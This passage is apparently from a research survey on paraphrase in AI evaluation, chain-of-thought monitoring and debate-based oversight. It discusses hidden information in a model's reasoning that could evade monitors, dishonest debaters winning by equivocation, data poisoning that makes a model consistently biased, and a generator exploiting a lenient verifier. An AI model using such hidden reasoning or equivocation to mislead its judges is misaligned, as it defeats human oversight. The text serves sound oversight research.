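They conclude that the filter's strictness does not affect their findings. That holds for the weaker models, but for the three strongest in the table, the rate fell by roughly 30% to 50% under the stricter filter. The numbers are small (about ten problems for GPT-4.1), so chance may play a part. Still, one would expect a larger drop for stronger models, because faulty rewordings are equally common for every model and so make up more of the apparent inconsistency of a model that makes few mistakes of its own.

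A reworded question is more likely to differ in meaning from the original when someone searches for rewordings that make a model fail. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a paraphrase generator for this purpose and counts a failure only if a check finds the new question equivalent to the old one. It reports that even stronger models fail on their worst rewordings. But the easiest way to change a model's answer is to change the question, so the generator may learn to produce the changes that the check misses, much as a model in training can learn to exploit a lenient verifier. To rule this out, people would have to read the successful rewordings, not only a random sample of all of them.

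Studies also differ in what they count as the same question. Romanou and colleagues accept a change if it keeps the correct answer and the necessary information intact, and 99.8% of the cases they checked passed. This standard suits exams but offers less guidance for requests without a single correct answer.

### When a new wording should change the answer

Emphasis can change what someone is asking. Someone who asks "Why did Ana sell the *car* to Ben?" might want to know why she kept the motorbike, while someone who asks "Why did Ana sell the car to *Ben*?" wants to know why she chose him over other buyers. The words are identical, so a filter that ignores formatting would treat the questions as the same.

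The tone of a question usually affects only part of the answer. If someone writes "I'm terrified, is this mole dangerous?", a good reply may be gentler than the reply to "Is this mole dangerous?", but it should contain the same medical assessment. Similarly, a French speaker who uses the formal *vous* would normally expect the reply to use it too. A strict comparison of whole replies would count differences in gentleness or formality as inconsistency.

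When a question has one correct answer, there is a strong case that a model should ignore wording altogether, because two contradictory answers can't both be right. Faghih and colleagues also argue that this is fairer, since people phrase questions differently depending on their dialect and how well they know the language. *POSIX* (2024) argues that if two models score equally well, users generally prefer the one that is less sensitive to wording.

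Safety testers also need to check reworded questions, because they can try only a few of the wordings that users will type, and a result that holds for one wording is weak evidence about the rest. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) measured whether models give in when a user pushes back, and found only moderate agreement between verdicts on three phrasings of the same case. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) notes that in surveys of models' political views, paraphrases and the order of the options can strongly affect the responses, which makes it hard to treat the responses as evidence of stable traits.

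However, wording is evidence about what a person wants. Someone who asks "Why's the sky blue?" and someone who asks "What accounts for the spectral distribution of diffuse skylight?" are asking for much the same explanation, but they probably need different versions of it, so a model that gave both the same reply would serve one of them badly.

A model that answers "yes" to every question passes any test that only rewards unchanged answers. *SCORE* (2026) guards against this in a system that answers questions about natural hazards. It pairs each paraphrase, which should keep the answer the same, with an edit to the hazard or location, which should change it. CheckList, a testing method from 2020, had already separated these two kinds of test.

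Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, show how easily someone can make a model consistently biased. They trained four models on 100 hostile question-and-answer pairs about a public figure, mixed with 100 ordinary ones. Mistral-7B then gave negative answers to 88% of new questions about that person. A rewording test would reveal little wrong with such consistent answers. In their audit, they therefore treat very uniform answers as a warning sign if other models disagree. Liao and colleagues later adapted this approach for images.

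A reply should give the same answer whenever the new wording asks the same question and makes the same assumptions, but its tone and level of detail can vary. Requiring the whole reply to stay the same is too strict, and for many requests it is wrong. The tester has to write down beforehand which part of the reply must not change.

### Rewording a model's own reasoning

Researchers also reword the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Many hope to supervise AI systems by reading this reasoning, but that would fail if the exact phrasing carried information that human readers don't notice.

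Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

1. The model writes its reasoning for a question.
2. Another language model rewords the first part, without seeing the question.
3. The first model continues from the reworded text and gives an answer.

Lanham and colleagues reworded a model's written reasoning but left the last part alone because it usually states the answer. Accuracy stayed nearly the same on almost all the tasks, no matter how much they reworded. They conclude that the particular phrasing is unlikely to be what makes written reasoning useful.

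That is reasonable evidence against one specific worry, but the answers may also have stayed the same because the model didn't need the reasoning. On the easier science questions, writing out the reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, so rewording it could hardly have made a difference. The result is stronger evidence on algebra problems, where reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. Even there, average accuracy may hide changes to individual answers, because some could have gone from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

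The test also does not show that the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that such tests measure whether outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside.

The rewording may also fail to remove the hidden information. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 used a newer test that trains one model on the original reasoning and another on a reworded version, then compares their performance. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) argues that equal performance could mean either that nothing was hidden or that the hidden information survived the rewording. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers an unchanged result more reassuring if the model that produced the reasoning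 never trained with the paraphraser and so had no chance to adapt to it.

A changed answer would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser may have altered the content. Lanham and colleagues print an example about what light and sound have in common. The original reasoning concludes that being waves is their only similarity and names option (C). The reworded version leaves out both the word "only" and the option.

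## Telling real disagreement from difference of wording in debate

In debate, as Irving and colleagues proposed it, a human judge chooses between two AI agents that know more than the judge. The judge can mistake a difference of wording for a disagreement, or miss a change of meaning. Training rewards the agent that wins, so the proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, the agents should learn to be honest.

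A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. In Irving and colleagues' example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge needs to settle only this last point, rather than compare everything about the two places.

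The two answers in a debate have to conflict, not just differ in meaning. "July 1969" and "20 July 1969" differ in meaning, but both can be correct dates for the same event. "Alaska" and "Bali" conflict only because the question asks for one best destination. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) avoids the need for two conflicting answers by having one model propose an answer and another criticise it. The two models still have to interpret that answer the same way.

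Restating an opponent's claim requires another judgement about meaning. If Alice says that most tests passed and Bob attacks the claim that all of them did, a single failed test refutes Bob's version but not Alice's. Bob's attack is fair only if Alice's claim entails his restatement. The restatement doesn't have to entail her claim, because refuting something that follows from a claim also refutes the claim.

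Finally, a term has to keep its meaning from one turn to the next. Changing it along the way is called equivocation.

### How equivocation can win

Suppose the question is whether the faulty leap-year program, which checks only for divisibility by four, will give the year 2100 the right number of days. The correct answer is no. Alice argues for yes with two claims:

1. The program handles leap years.
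2. A program that handles leap years gives 2100 the right number of days.

If Bob challenges claim 1, Alice replies that the program adds 29 February every fourth year, which is true. If he challenges claim 2 instead, she replies that handling leap years means applying the full rule, including the exception for years like 2100. Any program that applies the full rule will get 2100 right.

| Meaning of "handles leap years" | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
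|---|---|---|
| Adds 29 February every fourth year | True | False |
| Applies the full rule, with its exceptions | False | True |

No single meaning makes both claims true, but Alice can defend whichever one Bob attacks. The general argument that equivocation can win goes like this:

1. The judge reads only short statements and decides the debate on the one claim that the debaters end up disputing.
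2. A short statement can have one meaning that makes it true and another that makes it support the conclusion.
3. The opponent has to choose which step to challenge.
4. The debater can choose the meaning after seeing the challenge.
5. The debater can therefore defend the challenged step, and the judge may accept a conclusion that doesn't follow under any one meaning.

The first premise is the weakest here, because Bob could explain the switch to the judge in a sentence. Harder cases came up in 2019, when Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and others at OpenAI held debates between people about physics puzzles. In one, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and an air bubble inside it, and either to the volume under water or to the water displaced by the iceberg's weight. Honest debaters had trouble explaining switches between such meanings in the space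 they had. The judge couldn't rule against every ambiguous claim, because honest debaters make them too.

### Questioning an earlier copy

Barnes and Christiano's remedy, which they published in 2020, is cross-examination. It relies on the fact that people can copy an AI system and run it again from an earlier point:

1. Alice makes both claims, and the experimenters save a copy of Alice at that point.
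2. Bob asks the copy what "handles leap years" means. The copy doesn't know which claim Bob will challenge, so it can't fit its answer to the challenge.
3. If the copy gives the first meaning in the table, Bob challenges claim 2. If it gives the second, Bob challenges claim 1.
4. If Alice later switches to the other meaning, Bob shows the judge the copy's answer.

Bob can also question several copies and show the judge any contradictions between their answers. The judge reads only the answers that Bob quotes, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

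An early experiment by Irving and colleagues shows how much commitment can matter. Two programs argued about which handwritten digit was in an image. The judge, an image classifier, saw only the few pixels that they revealed in turn. In one version, the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start. In the other, it won if the judge ended up favouring any wrong digit. The honest program won this often:

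| Pixels revealed | No commitment | Commitment to one digit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In both versions, the dishonest program needs a wrong digit to score higher than the right one. The gain therefore comes from making the program choose that digit in advance. But the programs couldn't lie about pixels or reinterpret them, so the experiment doesn't show that cross-examination works in verbal debates.

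Irving and colleagues showed that, in theory, ordinary debate can solve any problem in PSPACE if the debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge can do only fast calculations. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under the same assumptions, debate with cross-examination can solve any problem in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. Cross-examination helps because it holds a debater to one long solution while the judge checks only small parts of it.

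Someone still has to decide whether the copy's answer means the same as Alice's later one. "It adds a day every fourth year" and "It inserts 29 February if the year is divisible by four" are the same answer to Bob's question. A judge who thinks they conflict would penalise honest rewording, but accepting anything similar would mean missing a real change of answer. Bob could make this easier by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether a program that gives 2100 a 29 February counts as handling leap years.

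The copy might also refuse to choose a meaning. If it does, Barnes and Christiano suggest that the debater shouldn't be able to use the claim. This discourages evasion, but an honest debater may have good reason to reject a badly worded question.

Cross-examination also doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Alice could use every word consistently in such an argument and still win.

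Barnes and Christiano reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they didn't compare judges' accuracy with and without it. Nobody seems to have measured how often debaters win by equivocating, or how much cross-examination reduces this.

### Protocols and experiments since 2025

Recent theoretical work has focused on obfuscated arguments. In prover-estimator debate, one AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. This design drops counterarguments, according to *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute. The agenda lists bringing them back, along with cross-examination, as an open problem.

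Ambiguity can also cause an estimator to produce the wrong probability. If it assigns equal probability to both meanings of "handles leap years", each of Alice's claims has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying these as if the claims were independent gives 0.25 for the pair. The correct probability is 0, because the claims are never both true under the same meaning. An estimator that interprets each claim in the way that makes it true would do even worse, because it would give each claim a probability near 1.

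Formal models of debate avoid ambiguity by not using ordinary language. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a version of cross-examination in which one debater states the probability that the next step of a computation will produce a 1, and the other either accepts this number or rejects it as inaccurate. A debater can't switch between two meanings of a probability, although the probability can still be wrong.

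*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) introduces a protocol that is simpler than prover-estimator debate and has stronger guarantees. Both protocols require problems to be stable enough, which roughly means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the result much. A change in a claim's meaning can cause a much larger error, moving the claim's probability from near 1 to near 0.

Buhl and colleagues outline how a company could use debate to argue that an AI research agent is safe. One of their key assumptions is that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough. Equivocation would threaten that assumption, though they don't list it separately. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements. This should remove many disputes about words such as "fair", but it would still allow the leap-year argument, which contains no value judgement.

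Experiments with judges don't isolate equivocation either. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges could question the debaters between turns, so they could ask what a word meant. But the debater, unlike a saved copy, already knows what the opponent has said. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such gain. These figures include errors from every cause, so they don't show how many of the remaining errors came from shifts in meaning.

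*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports another experiment, on whether rhetorical strategies give one side an advantage with human judges. The paper notes that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Cross-examination has the same limit, because a judge may not see why two definitions conflict.

### Chalmers's test for verbal disputes

Sometimes two debaters agree on all the relevant facts and disagree only about a word. The philosopher William James described people arguing over whether a man who walks around a tree also goes round a squirrel on its trunk, when the squirrel keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. He does if "go round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. Once the people arguing separate these two meanings, their disagreement is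 resolved.

David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), proposes a test that doesn't require a definition of the contested term:

1. Ban the term.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two sides still disagree about, where that disagreement is part of the original one. Roughly, settling the new disagreement should also settle the old one.
3. If there is such a sentence, and the dispute about it isn't itself verbal, the original dispute was at least partly about facts. If there is none, the original dispute was probably just verbal.

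Suppose Alice and Bob can no longer use the phrase "handles leap years". If they both accept that the program adds 29 February every fourth year and makes no exception for 2100, their dispute over claim 1 was verbal. But they still disagree about whether the program gives 2100 the right number of days, so their main dispute is real.

The test also exposes the equivocation. In one variant, Chalmers replaces a contested term with two new ones, one for each meaning. Here they could be "handles₁" for adding a day every fourth year and "handles₂" for applying the full rule. Alice can then say that the program handles₁ leap years, and that any program that handles₂ them gets 2100 right, but it doesn't follow that the program gets 2100 right.

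Chalmers doesn't offer the test as a mechanical procedure. Someone has to judge whether the remaining disagreement is verbal, which is the kind of question the test was supposed to answer. Banning a word also achieves little if the debaters can use a synonym. They may disagree about which words are synonyms, so Quine's doubts about synonymy apply here too.

The test can also fail when there are no other words for stating the disagreement. Two people may agree on everything about an action except whether it is right. If they can't use "right", "ought" or any other moral term, they may be unable to state their disagreement, but that doesn't make it verbal. Chalmers calls such disputes "bedrock" and gives disputes about consciousness as another example.

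A verbal dispute can matter. If a contract promises software that "handles leap years", for example, a court may have to decide what the phrase means. When nothing like this is at stake, the natural response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over, as Cohnitz (2020) describes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*. A debate that must have a winner doesn't allow this, so its rules would need to permit a draw.

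Chalmers's test is meant to find what two sides really disagree about, but AI debaters rewarded in training for winning may deny a fact they would otherwise accept. An alternative is to let them change sides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models share the goal of finding the right answer. Each looks for the crux of their disagreement and may adopt the other's answer. If the crux turns out to be a word, a sensible next step would be to ban that word from the debate.

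### Models that talk until they agree

Researchers also use "debate" for a looser practice in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own until they agree. Unlike a vote over independent samples from one model, each answer can influence the next. Programs detect agreement in several ways:

- **Counting answers.** *ARLArena* (2026) describes a version that stops when more than half of the models give the same solution.
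- **Asking the models.** In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), a prompt shows a model the group's final answer and asks for the exact word "AGREE" or "DISAGREE".
- **Using a judge.** In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), an LLM judge rates how strongly one model's reply agrees with what another model wrote.

Suppose three models answer "Canberra", "Canberra, in the ACT" and "Sydney". A program that compares exact strings finds no majority and starts another round. In the *ARLArena* version, the program picks an answer at random if there is still no majority after the last round. If the three answers haven't changed, it returns "Sydney" a third of the time, even though two of the models agree on Canberra.

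Vague answers can hide a real disagreement. If one model would date the Apollo 11 landing to 16 July 1969 and another to 20 July, both can reply "AGREE" to "July 1969". Chalmers calls it verbal agreement when two sides accept the same sentence but understand it differently. Here both models may interpret the answer the same way, but it omits the day, on which they differ. Asking each model for the exact day would reveal the disagreement.

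A judge's standard can also be loose on purpose. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* instructs its judge to count a reply as strong agreement if it clearly supports the other model's central position, even if it disagrees about minor details. That suits a study of how models influence each other's opinions, but it would be a risky rule for ending a discussion if one of those details is the answer.

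*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much these mistakes could affect accuracy. Groups ended with the right answer about a third of the time when their first majority was wrong, and with a wrong answer about 9% of the time when it was right. A false merge can therefore end a discussion that might have corrected an error, while a false split can prolong one in which a group abandons a right answer. If these rates held for every extra discussion, continuing would improve accuracy on average as long as the first majority was right less than about 78% of the time.

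They also report "premature consensus" in 59.6% of 3,211 failed discussions. This label covers groups that settled on an answer too early, so the figure doesn't measure how often a program mistook different answers for agreement. In some tasks, the models answered with an option letter or one of two labels, which leaves little room for differences in wording.

It is also unclear how much premature consensus contributes to failure. In one comparison, Pitre and colleagues found it in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones, but the labelling prompt for the failures was written on the assumption that something had gone wrong. In a separate set of 304 discussions, half of them successful, the labelling model wasn't given the outcomes, and premature consensus was about equally common in successes and failures.

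Nobody seems to have measured how often these systems mistake a paraphrase for disagreement or a vague compromise for consensus. Researchers could do so by asking people whether the final answers agree and comparing their judgments with the program's.
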